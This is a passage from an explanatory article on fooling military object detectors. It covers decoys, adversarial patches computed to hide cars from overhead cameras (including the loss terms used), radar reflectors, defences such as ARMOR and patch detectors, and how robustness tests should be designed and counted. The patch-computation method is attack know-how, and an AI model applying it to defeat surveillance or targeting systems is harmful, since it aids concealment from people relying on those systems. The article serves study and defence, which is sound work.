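Maurin's main example is the unarmed drones that Russia mixes with armed ones in its air attacks. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back towards its source and so makes the small drone look like an armed one. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. These drones fool air-defence radar rather than image recognition, but an inflatable tank can also draw fire from a weapon that costs far more than the decoy.

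In purely financial terms, a decoy is worthwhile when p(W + V) is greater than C, where C is the cost of the decoy, p is the chance that it draws a weapon, W is the price of that weapon, and V is the average value of what the weapon would otherwise have destroyed. A $10,000 decoy pays for itself if it has a 1 in 50 chance of drawing a $500,000 interceptor, even if V is zero.

Decoys are harder to justify against cheap weapons. A Hornet reportedly costs $6,000, so a $10,000 imitation lorry loses money if it only uses up Hornets, but it can still be worthwhile if it saves real lorries. Suppose a lorry is worth $50,000 and a Hornet aimed at one destroys it half the time, so V is $25,000. The decoy then pays for itself if it draws a drone about one time in three. Defenders can also lower W by developing cheaper weapons, as Ukraine has with the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs $2,500 according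 to Maurin, a quarter of the price of a $10,000 decoy.

Decoys can also waste an analyst's time even if nobody fires at them. In the earlier vehicle park example, a detector made 45 true reports and about one false one. If an opponent adds 100 decoys and the detector reports them as often as real vehicles, the analyst receives 90 more false reports and precision falls from 98% to 33%. Rejecting the decoys takes four and a half hours at three minutes each. Raising the detection threshold won't help because good decoys score as high as real vehicles.

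Maurin writes that in the worst case for the deceiver, the opponent examines the decoy and rejects it, but the decoy has still taken up the opponent's attention. Maurin also says that decoys' effect on automated classifiers is a proposal and has not been observed in battle. The article opens with a fake radio call that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker near Pokrovsk, an example of deceiving people rather than classifiers.

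Decoys, like paint patterns, may lose their effect over time. Maurin suggests that a new imitation may work at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognise it. Someone must first confirm that the object was a decoy, for instance from wreckage or a closer photograph. Otherwise, its picture could enter the training set labelled "tank" and train the next version of the detector to classify such decoys as tanks.

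## Patterns computed to defeat a detector

Someone with a copy of a drone's software can calculate a pattern that will confuse it, whereas whoever painted stripes on the Russian lorries had to guess. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that a program computes from a model to make the model err when the pattern is in view. Such patches work very well when researchers paste them into digital images, but outdoor results conflict. Printed patches cut a car detector's average scores by 25% to 80% in one field test but had little or no effect in another.

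### How a program computes a patch

Training adjusts a detector's weights to fit a set of images. To compute a patch, a program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's colours instead. It pastes the patch onto pictures of cars, runs the detector, and calculates which slight changes in colour would lower the detector's scores. It then makes those changes and repeats the process with other pictures. The program also varies the patch's size, angle and brightness at random, because a pattern that works only under one exact set of conditions would fail outdoors.

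Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, computed patches to hide cars from an overhead camera. Their program minimised

L(P) = max(S) + δN(P) + γV(P)

Here P is the patch, and S is the set of objectness scores, which estimate whether each candidate box contains an object. A car goes undetected only if every box on it scores below the threshold, so the program tries to lower the highest score. N and V penalise patterns that would not survive printing and photography, and δ and γ set the weight of each penalty.

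N, the non-printability score, adds up the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce. With red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1, a vivid green pixel of (0, 1, 0) whose closest printable match is (0.1, 0.8, 0.2) adds 0.3. Without this penalty, the pattern would contain colours that the printer has to replace, and the replacements might remove the part of the pattern that affects the detector.

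The total variation, V, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If a colour value changes by 0.3 between a pixel and one neighbour and by 0.4 between that pixel and another, the pixel adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 to V. Keeping V low favours broad areas of colour over fine speckle, which a distant camera would blur into an even tone.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied the smoothness penalty for strips placed around a car. With no penalty, the strips lowered the detector's scores by an average of 33%. The average reduction rose to about 80% with a moderate penalty, but was only 47% with a very strong one because the pattern had become almost a single colour. The moderate penalty probably helped even in digital images because the program shrinks the pattern to fit a small car, which blurs fine detail much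 as distance does.

### Why a real attacker cannot change every pixel

Early methods of fooling classifiers changed every pixel of an image slightly. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf showed in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* that this still works on thermal video of military vehicles. They computed a faint pattern that changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, which an untrained viewer would hardly notice. A pattern computed from vehicles 1,500 m away reduced the detector's mAP by an average of 89% at seven other distances. Random noise of the same strength reduced it by less than 1%, so the detector failed because of the particular pattern rather than the strength of the disturbance.

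Outdoors, however, most pixels show ground and objects that the attacker doesn't control. To add such a pattern, the attacker would have to break into the camera or the link between the camera and the detector. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an intruder with that much access could do more destructive things than alter pixels. A patch doesn't require this access because it changes only a small part of the scene, and the attacker can put it there by hand.

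### White-box and black-box attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model, so they usually train a substitute, compute a pattern that defeats it, and hope that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also defeats the target.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of everyday subjects, such as cars and dogs, and let the attacker alter every pixel. The classifier correctly identified 73% of unaltered pictures.

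| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Keeping the classifier secret protected it very little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the images may have been so uniform that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target. They also tested a defence in which the owner splits the training data, trains several models and holds the others in reserve in case an opponent steals the one in use. Each model learned from only a third of the data and was therefore weaker, with 10% to 12% accuracy under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

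Knowing the detector made more difference for patches on cars. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave a detector extra training on images of one street, where it then scored cars at 0.96 on average. A patch computed from the detector as it was before the extra training lowered the average to 0.36, and one computed from the retrained detector lowered it to 0.14. A patch computed from the earlier version lowered the average of a smaller detector of a different design only from 0.66 to 0.55.

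An armed force can keep its detector's weights secret, but if the detector started as a public model, an opponent already has a good substitute. An opponent who recovers a crashed drone may also be able to extract the detector from it.

### On the roof or beside the car

Woo and Lee compared three placements for a patch: a sheet on the car's roof, three strips on the ground around the car, and two strips on either side of it. They used a white-box attack on YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, which they trained on overhead images of cars. For some patches, they also added simulated rain, fog, snow and other changes to the training images.

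Their main measure is the average reduction in objectness score. If a car's score drops from 0.90 to 0.18, that is an 80% reduction. They also report mAP, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Patch (digital test, clear images) | Reduction in score | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2% |
| Roof, random pattern | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Roof, computed | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Roof, computed with weather | 53.8% | 4.1% |
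| Three strips, random pattern | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Three strips, computed | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Three strips, computed with weather | 79.4% | 4.9% |
| Two strips, computed | 67.4% | 10.9% |
| Two strips, computed with weather | 66.5% | 5.5% |

Woo and Lee conclude that strips around the car worked best digitally and that simulated weather did not help. Both conclusions hold for the reduction in score but not for mAP. By mAP, the roof patch was the strongest, and training with weather strengthened the attack in every position. The same was true when they added weather to the test images. The choice of measure matters less than it seems, because a car that normally scores 0.90 would score about 0.25 with the roof patch and 0.13 with the strips, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it in both cases.

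A random pattern on the roof lowered mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, a drop nearly three quarters as large as the one the computed pattern caused. Much of the loss therefore came from simply covering the roof with something unfamiliar, although Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computed patterns.

### The field tests of 2021

Woo and Lee report the same outdoor figures as Du and colleagues, including the number of video frames, and cite Du and colleagues in the table, so the two publications appear to describe one field test. For this test, Du and colleagues printed roof patches of 1.19 by 0.84 m and strips 3.2 m long, and put them on or around three cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m.

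Wind, light and camera movement make it hard to film the same scene twice, so the objectness score ratio divides the average score in frames with the patch by the average in frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch cut the average score by three quarters.

For a grey car parked in the sun on the street, the roof patch gave a ratio of 0.251 and the strips gave 0.429. For a white car, the ratios were 0.285 and 0.748. The roof patch did better in both cases, which are the only direct outdoor comparisons between the two positions. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch staying in place on the car, while the effect of strips depends on their exact position relative to it. The roof patch also worked on moving cars, with ratios of 0.343 and 0.286. A driver can park between strips without altering the car, but strips cannot hide a car that drives away.

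Results from the drone were less consistent. The ratio was 0.208 for a blue car in shade, 0.509 for the grey car in sun and 0.746 for the white car in sun. Du and colleagues report scores above 0.9 for cars without patches in the car park. From a score of 0.9, the patch would lower the white car's average to about 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would usually still detect it.

The published outdoor results don't include any for a random pattern or a plain sheet of paper. In the digital version of the car park test, a random pattern on the roof lowered scores by 51%, compared with 88% for the computed one. Some of the outdoor effect may therefore have come from covering the roof, which a tarpaulin would also do.

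The attackers in these tests also had unusual advantages. They knew the detector's weights and computed the patch using 780 photographs of the street, taken from the same height as the later video. An army hiding lorries from an enemy drone would seldom know where the drone would fly or what its camera would see.

### What practical limits cost the attacker

In the study with simulated vehicles mentioned earlier, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory tested patterns that a crew might be able to apply. They covered whole vehicles instead of putting a sheet on the roof, and added one restriction after another. To calculate the success rate, they took the number of vehicles that the detector found before the attack but missed afterwards, subtracted the number it found only after the attack, and divided the result by the number it found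 before the attack.

They computed the patterns with one rendering program and then tested them again in a second, more realistic one:

| Pattern | First renderer | Second renderer |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Blocks about 15 cm wide | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Windows and similar parts left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Blocks, clear windows, few colours chosen by the program | 68.4% | 42.2% |
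| Blocks, clear windows, five colours taken from the background | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in five background colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Altered body shape, ordinary paint | 89.8% | 78.9% |

Using coarse blocks, which are much easier to paint or stick on than fine detail, weakened the attack only a little. Leaving the windows clear so that the driver can see weakened it much more. Changing the shape of the vehicle's body worked well in both renderers, but the changes had to be large, which would make the vehicle expensive to modify and awkward to drive.

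The most practical pattern, made of coarse stickers in five colours, hid only 12.7% of vehicles in the first renderer but 44.6% in the second. Random blocks in the same colours hid 20.2% in the second renderer, so computing the pattern added roughly 24 percentage points. Because the pattern's success varied so much between the two simulations, neither figure is a good prediction of how well it would hide a real lorry.

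The simulated images had a resolution of 12.5 cm per pixel. At that resolution, the roof patch that Du and colleagues used would cover about 10 by 7 pixels, which Yeghiazaryan and colleagues considered too small to be effective.

### RAND's desert test

Zhang and colleagues argue that patches meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers suggest. Their main evidence is a test in the California desert, where a drone filmed a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m). The Jeep carried printed patches up to 4 feet square. The attack was white-box, and the digital versions of the patches had reduced detection to nearly zero on all three models the researchers describe.

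"Nearly zero" refers to mAP, which falls when a detector misses objects but also when it raises false alarms. The team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), reports that on one model the large patch lowered mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the vehicle in most images, but the patch caused so many false alarms that precision collapsed. On another model, the patch did hide vehicles, and average recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01.

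The two accounts of the outdoor result don't quite agree. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches disrupted detection at a height of about 100 feet, where the models drew boxes around two parts of the Jeep instead of the whole, but stopped working above that. Hartnett and colleagues write that they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Both statements may be true, since the patches were meant to cause false detections within their own area and suppress detection of nearby objects, and splitting a Jeep into two boxes is a different error. Neither publication reports how many frames contained detection errors of any kind.

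The patches that Du and colleagues made worked from 40 and 60 m (about 130 and 200 feet), so 100 feet is not a general limit. A likely reason is that they matched the size of the digital patch to that of the printed one. Hartnett and colleagues computed one patch on satellite images in which it would have covered a square 48 m wide, then printed it about 40 times smaller. In one digital example, they cancelled the patch's effect by shrinking either the patch or the background to 89.5% of its size.

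The two teams also had different aims. Du and colleagues computed patterns to lower objectness scores, while the RAND team computed patches to maximise the detector's total error, which includes false alarms as well as misses. The RAND team's task was also harder because it had no pictures of the desert site to use in computing the patches. The patches' failure is therefore good evidence that a patch made for one set of images may not work in another, but weak evidence of what an opponent who knows the place and the camera could achieve.

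Defeating a detector with a computed pattern is much harder when the images come from a satellite or a high-flying aircraft. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field, so it could protect only a stationary object. They also note that an attacker often has cheaper and more effective options than a computed pattern.

### A detection every 3.3 seconds?

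Zhang and colleagues add that even a patch that works 99% of the time would not hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, or once every 3.3 seconds. A tracking program could then join these detections into a path.

According to a note in their report, this assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If so, with a 1% chance of detection per frame at 30 frames per second, the chance of at least one detection in t seconds is 1 − 0.99^(30t), which is 63% after 3.3 seconds and 95% after 10.

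Successive frames of video are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. When van Lier and colleagues trained their detector, they kept only every fifteenth frame because neighbouring ones added nothing new. Suppose a detector succeeds in 1% of frames and its result stays the same for a full second at a time. Its successes then come in one-second bursts about 100 seconds apart. In the extreme case, the patch works throughout 99 flights and fails throughout the hundredth. RAND's finding that the effect depended on altitude suggests long runs of success or failure, since the patch appears at the same scale while a drone holds its height.

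Isolated detections are also hard to use. A lorry travelling at 50 km/h covers 46 m in 3.3 seconds, and two detections that far apart are easy to connect on an empty desert track but not on a busy road. A tracker that accepts a single frame as evidence must also accept every single-frame false alarm. If it requires two detections within a given second, the chance of getting them is only 3.6%, even if errors are independent.

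The argument is stronger when the drone moves around the vehicle, because the patch can fail at each new angle or distance. It is also stronger for the patches that researchers have tested outdoors, none of which came close to 99%.

### Reflectors against radar

Paint and paper have little effect on a radar image. An opponent must alter the echo, and the cheapest tool for this is a corner reflector, which has three metal faces at right angles that send the beam back towards the radar. A reflector about a foot wide appears as a very bright spot.

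Zhang and colleagues simulated such reflectors in SAR images made by pasting vehicles from the MSTAR set into larger scenes. Their detector's mAP was 57% without reflectors, 32% with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, and 57% with reflectors scattered at random. After they retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, its mAP was 56%. They conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide, especially because the enemy can infer from a bright spot that something man-made is there.

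The recovery to 56% depends on the defender already knowing about the reflectors and having examples to train on. The researchers simulated the echo the same way for training and testing, but a real reflector could be larger, off-centre or one of several. They expect a large enough reflector, or a group of them, could obscure a vehicle completely, in which case retraining would not help. The report also gives no score for the retrained detector on vehicles without reflectors.

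### Training a detector to withstand patches

ARMOR, a defence that Wang and colleagues propose, changes the images used to train the detector. The detector first trains on ordinary pictures of the place where it will work. ARMOR then blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random colours on each car, so the detector must learn to find cars from their visible parts. In the last phase, ARMOR mixes the original pictures back in.

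Against an attacker who knew the defence, random patches alone raised the average score of attacked cars from 0.14 to 0.25, and blacking out the background raised it to 0.59. But the detector had learned to report almost anything that wasn't black, and its average precision on ordinary images dropped to 0.64. Mixing in the original pictures brought average precision back to 1.00 and raised the score under attack to 0.62.

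Wang and colleagues used the street images that Du and colleagues had collected, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The table gives the average score for cars:

| Detector | No patch | Digital patch, attacker unaware of defence | Digital patch, attacker aware of defence | Printed patch, attacker unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the street | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary training on the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
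| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The average of 0.62 is above the usual threshold of 0.5, but with a standard deviation of 0.20, about 27% of the cars would still score below 0.5 if the scores were normally distributed. Wang and colleagues also tried other versions of the informed attack, and the strongest lowered the average to 0.48. They tested printed patches only with attackers who did not know about the defence, so we don't know how well ARMOR would work outdoors against an informed attacker.

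Lowering the detection threshold may be a simpler remedy. Under the informed attack, the detector with ordinary street training gave cars an average score of only 0.14, but its average precision, which covers all thresholds, was 0.95. The cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the picture, so a much lower threshold would have recovered most of them with few false alarms. This depends on a familiar scene in which little else looks like a car. In a wide search with a million candidates, a threshold that low could produce more false reports than an analyst could check.

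ARMOR also assumes that the defender has several hundred labelled images from the place of use. A city that watches its own streets can collect them, but an army usually cannot over enemy territory. In a test with small moving model cars, whose blur differed from anything in training, ARMOR scored cars without patches at 0.65, against 0.95 for ordinary training. It still did better on patched cars, at 0.59 against 0.23.

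### Searching for the patch itself

A bold pattern on a car's roof may be easier to detect than the car itself. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained a detector to find ten patches from earlier research. Its F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally, was 0.999 out of 1.

Van Etten then computed 24 new patches to hide cars, buses, vans and lorries in varied drone images, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38, but the patch detector averaged 0.68, so the patches were on average easier to find than unpatched vehicles. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to detect.

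The patch detector averaged 0.73 on 12 of the 14 patches it had not trained on, close to its 0.75 average on the ten it had. But it scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on the other two, which were black and white. Van Etten suspects that they differed too much from the training patches. If so, an opponent has good reason to design patches unlike those a detector was trained on. Van Etten pasted all the patches in digitally and did not try to compute one that would defeat both detectors at once.

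Some programs look for unusual texture instead of known patterns, so they don't need example patches. Wang and colleagues tested one called PAD, which covers any suspected patch before the vehicle detector runs. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, cars had an average score of 0.48 with PAD in use. In one example, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector missed that car even after PAD had covered the patch. Sending the location of a suspected patch to an analyst may be more useful than erasing the patch, although an attacker could then place spare patches on empty ground as decoys.

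### Several scales and several sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommend running detectors on the same image at several scales and combining the results, because patches are sensitive to size. They did not test this defence, although the digital check in which a slight change of size cancelled a patch supports it. The defence relies on the attacker not having prepared for a range of sizes. Du and colleagues varied the size of their patches during computation so that they would work at different sizes, but Hartnett and colleagues tried the same with one of theirs and saw no improvement. Each extra scale also adds false alarms.

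They also recommend combining different kinds of sensor, since a printed patch that fools a camera does not affect a radar. Experiments by van Lier and colleagues offer some indirect support. A pattern computed for a daylight camera lowered mAP by 75% on that camera's images, but by only 7% on thermal images taken by day and 2% on those taken at night. Patterns computed for thermal images carried over somewhat better, lowering mAP on the daylight camera's images by 18% to 29%. Each kind of image had its own detector, so the change of detector may account for some of the difference.

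The benefit of adding radar to a camera depends on how the system combines their reports. Suppose a patch makes the camera miss 95% of vehicles, the radar misses 20%, and their errors are independent. If the system reports a vehicle whenever either sensor finds one, it misses 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. If it requires both to agree, it finds only 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%, compared with 80% for the radar alone. The first rule is better against concealment, but it passes on the false alarms of both sensors, so a decoy has to fool only one of them.

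A majority vote among three sensors fails when two err together. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. By their account, two of the car's three sensors (a camera, radar and a laser scanner) failed to identify the woman, who was pushing a bicycle. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, discarding her previous path each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep a continuous record of each object, however the sensors currently classify it. Such a record would also help with a patched vehicle that a detector recognises only now and then.

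Camera and radar can fail together, since neither can detect a vehicle inside a shed. Combining them also requires both to observe the same place at nearly the same time, which a small attack drone with a single camera cannot do.

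## How robustness is measured

Robustness is how well a system performs under a stated set of changes. A detector may work well in haze but fail when netting covers the target, so calling it "robust" means little without stating the changes, their strength, the performance measure and the threshold. A complete claim might be that, at a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds at least 80% of lorries in haze that halves image contrast.

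Suppose a tester measures the recall of two detectors on lorries in four conditions:

| Condition | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Haze | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Shade | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Under a net | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Detectors A and B have the same average, but they suit different uses. If 85% of the lorries are in clear conditions and 5% are in each of the others, A finds about 92% of them and B about 81%. If the opponent covers every lorry with a net, A finds 40% and B 75%.

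Deshmukh and colleagues point out that equal gains in mean average precision (mAP) can also hide quite different improvements, with different risks in use. The metric does not weight errors by their consequences, so a missed missile launcher counts the same as any other missed object of its class.

### Average cases, worst cases and opponents who adapt

An average-case test estimates Σ p(c)r(c), where r(c) is the recall in condition c and p(c) is the share of future images taken in that condition. This works for weather, since records show how often fog occurs, but not for deception, because the opponent chooses p(c).

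A worst-case test reports the lowest r(c) across a stated set of conditions. A tester can measure every condition in a set of four, but not every pattern that fits on a one-metre sheet. The tester then has to search for a pattern that gives a low r(c), and the result shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. A weak search can therefore make a detector look more robust than it is.

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The patch defence ARMOR, described earlier, protected cars less well once the attacker knew about it. Researchers should therefore report what the attacker knew, what they could change, and how many attempts they made.

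### Designing a fair test

A fair test changes one condition at a time, as in the comparison of sunlit and shaded vehicles proposed earlier, but testing conditions separately may not show how they act together. Suppose recall is 0.95 in the open, 0.90 in shade and 0.70 under a net. Adding the separate losses of 5 and 25 points gives an expected recall of 0.65 for a net in shade, but the true figure could be 0.30 if the shade hides the features that the net leaves visible.

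Testing every combination of settings soon takes many tests. Five factors with three settings each make 243 combinations. Eleven well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings from different factors at least once, but they cannot measure the size of every joint effect.

The tester should also fix the threshold before seeing the results. Suppose haze lowers typical lorry scores from 0.7 to 0.4. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 will then miss most of the lorries. A tester who lowers the threshold to 0.3 for the hazy images will report good recall, but an operator whose threshold is still 0.5 will not get that recall. Adjusting for haze is fair if the tester writes the rule beforehand and the system can apply it without knowing where the lorries are.

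The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI systems, warns that the same training data can produce different models on different runs. If a method's scores vary by two points between runs, a one-point advantage for a new method is no evidence that it works better.

### Near-duplicates and reused test images

The manual requires an independent test set that shares no "instance" with the data used in development. Testers must withhold it from the developers, and it should include conditions absent from the training data.

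Requiring that the training and test sets have "no common instance" is a weak rule if an instance means one image. It would allow two photographs of a lorry taken a second apart to be split between the sets, and a network that has memorised the first will probably recognise the second. Such leakage probably helped the networks that identified vehicles in the ATRNet-STAR radar set from the surrounding ground alone. A safer rule is to divide the data by whatever is supposed to be new. Testing a network on unfamiliar places requires keeping whole places out of training, and testing it on unfamiliar lorries requires keeping out every image of certain lorries. The Department of Defense also suggests measuring how similar the test and training sets are, which could expose near-duplicates that the basic rule allows.

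Withholding the test set also keeps developers from overstating a detector's recall by picking the version that scores best on it. Suppose they compare 20 versions on 200 lorries, and every version would find 80% of lorries in the long run. Chance alone gives each measured recall a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average. Versions of one detector tend to miss the same lorries, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but developers can measure it only on fresh images.

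### Sorting errors by type

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, describe a program that compares a detector's boxes with the reference boxes and sorts the errors into six types:

| Type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Classification | Wrong class, IoU of at least 0.5 |
| Localisation | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Duplicate | Right class and place, but a higher-scoring box already matches the object |
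| Background | IoU of no more than 0.1 with any object |
| Missed | An undetected object that no classification or localisation error explains |

The program then corrects one type of error at a time and recalculates average precision. In the earlier example of five lorries, average precision was 0.68. Removing the false alarms on the shed and the container raises it to 0.80. Correcting the miss instead, by leaving the fifth lorry out of the count, raises it to 0.85. The miss therefore lowered average precision more than the two false alarms did.

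Correcting both types of error raises average precision to 1.00, but the gain from each correction depends on the order. Correcting the false alarms adds 0.12 if the program does it first and 0.15 if it does it second. Bolya and colleagues therefore correct each type of error separately, always starting from the original detector's results. An older tool corrected errors cumulatively and left background errors until near the end, which exaggerated the importance of background errors.

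### What the error types leave unexplained

An error type describes how a box relates to an object, so different causes can produce the same type. TIDE may record a localisation error if a detector includes a vehicle's shadow in the box, and it could record the same error if a net covers half the vehicle.

The types do not reliably identify the faulty part of the detector either. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, examined the internal steps of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The detectors missed 28.8% and 32.7% of the objects, for these reasons:

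| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| An adjustment moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier took the object for background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier chose another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A badly placed box outscored a good one and replaced it | 7.1% | 6.6% |

TIDE attributed about 40% of the misses to poor localisation, alone or together with a wrong class. The classifier caused most of these misses, often by scoring a badly placed box above a better one, so improving the part of the detector that adjusts boxes would have gained almost nothing.

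The reasons for errors also varied with the images. When people turned objects to unusual angles in front of a robot, the detectors mostly chose the wrong class. On images from robots exploring underground, the classifier mistook the object for background in 83% to 95% of misses. The types of error found on web photographs are therefore a poor guide to those in the field.

Even the internal analysis identifies only which component failed. Shade, a net or a printed patch could each make a classifier mistake a lorry for background. To find out which one did, the tester has to remove the suspected cause and run the detector again, as in the background-only controls for radar images.

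### How many trials without a failure?

If a detector fails independently with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true failure rate of 1%, a tester would see no failures in 300 trials 4.9% of the time. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For n trials, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

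About 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 are needed to support a rate below 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

In the wide satellite search described earlier, the false-alarm rate had to fall to 0.0045% for half the reports to be correct. To demonstrate that rate, a system would have to process about 67,000 independent pieces of clutter without a false alarm. Archives of satellite images can supply that much clutter, but a field trial with a few hired vehicles cannot.

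Reporting results by condition leaves fewer trials behind each result. If a tester spreads 300 trials evenly over ten conditions, each condition gets 30, and even with no failures in those 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. These limits apply only to conditions like those in the sample. Withstanding 300 randomly chosen patches is weak evidence that a system will withstand a patch an opponent has searched for.

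### Why 300 frames are not 300 trials

At 30 frames per second, 300 frames make only ten seconds of video, and neighbouring frames usually give the same result.

A common approximation for the number of independent trials is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each clip, and ρ is the correlation between results within a clip. With a correlation of 0.9, ten clips of 30 frames are equivalent to about 11 independent trials, so a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate as high as roughly 24%, rather than the 1% for 300 independent frames.

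Testers can avoid the mistake by counting each clip or flight as one sample when they calculate uncertainty, and by keeping all of its images together in either the training set or the test set. Separate flights may still share the same vehicle, site and weather. For example, the outdoor patch tests by Du and colleagues covered three cars, however many frames the cameras recorded.

### What counts as a successful attack?

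An attack's success rate depends on which objects the tester counts. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 plain lorries. After the crews add patches, it finds only 12, all of them among the original 60. The attack's success rate is 80% if the tester counts only the 60 lorries detected at first, but 88% if the tester counts all 100.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newly hidden, as a share of those found before | 48 / 60 | 80% |
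| Newly hidden, as a share of all lorries | 48 / 100 | 48% |
| Missed after the attack, as a share of all lorries | 88 / 100 | 88% |

The 88% figure includes 40 lorries that the detector would have missed without the patch. The 80% figure best describes the patch's effect on lorries the detector would otherwise have found, but a commander who wants to know how many of the 100 lorries will benefit needs the 48% figure.

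The measured success rate also depends on whether the tester counts frames or objects. A patch might hide each lorry in 90% of frames, yet the detector could still find every lorry at least once during the flight. The attack's success rate would then be 90% by frame and zero by lorry. Average confidence scores can also mislead. A patch that lowers every score from 0.90 to 0.55 reduces the average by 39% but hides nothing at a detection threshold of 0.5. Whatever the measure, the tester should repeat the trial with a plain sheet of the same size to isolate the effect of the pattern.

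Ordinary performance figures also depend on the choice of denominator. Taylor and colleagues propose the measure (1 + detections) / (1 + true targets + false alarms). Their detector, which found 133 cars and raised 5 false alarms, would score 0.77 if all 167 cars count as targets and 0.89 if only the 145 visible ones do. On the full set, a detector that found 137 cars with 10 false alarms would score almost the same as theirs, so the score also doesn't show the balance between misses and false alarms.

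### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on attacks against AI. The first was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD* page, existing evaluations rely on simple measures that may have little to do with security, and existing defences work only against particular attacks. GARD researchers built Armory, a virtual platform for repeatable tests of defences. They also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches, and a toolbox of attacks and defences.

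According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. It planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024, and the Pentagon requested no money for it in 2025.

Its successor, SABER, moves the tests outdoors. DARPA's *SABER* page says that researchers have usually tested attacks under "relatively pristine control" and not demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to fielded systems remain largely unknown. SABER is assembling a red team, a group that plays the opponent, to attack existing military systems with physical objects, computed patterns, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a two-year programme with a nine-month exercise against self-driving ground vehicles,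 followed by one against drones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will receive different amounts of information about its targets and must consider several sensors at once.

The two exercises differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement. This variety helps show whether an attack works under a range of conditions, but if it works better against the drone, comparing the two exercises isn't enough to determine why.

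Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the programme's main measure of the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

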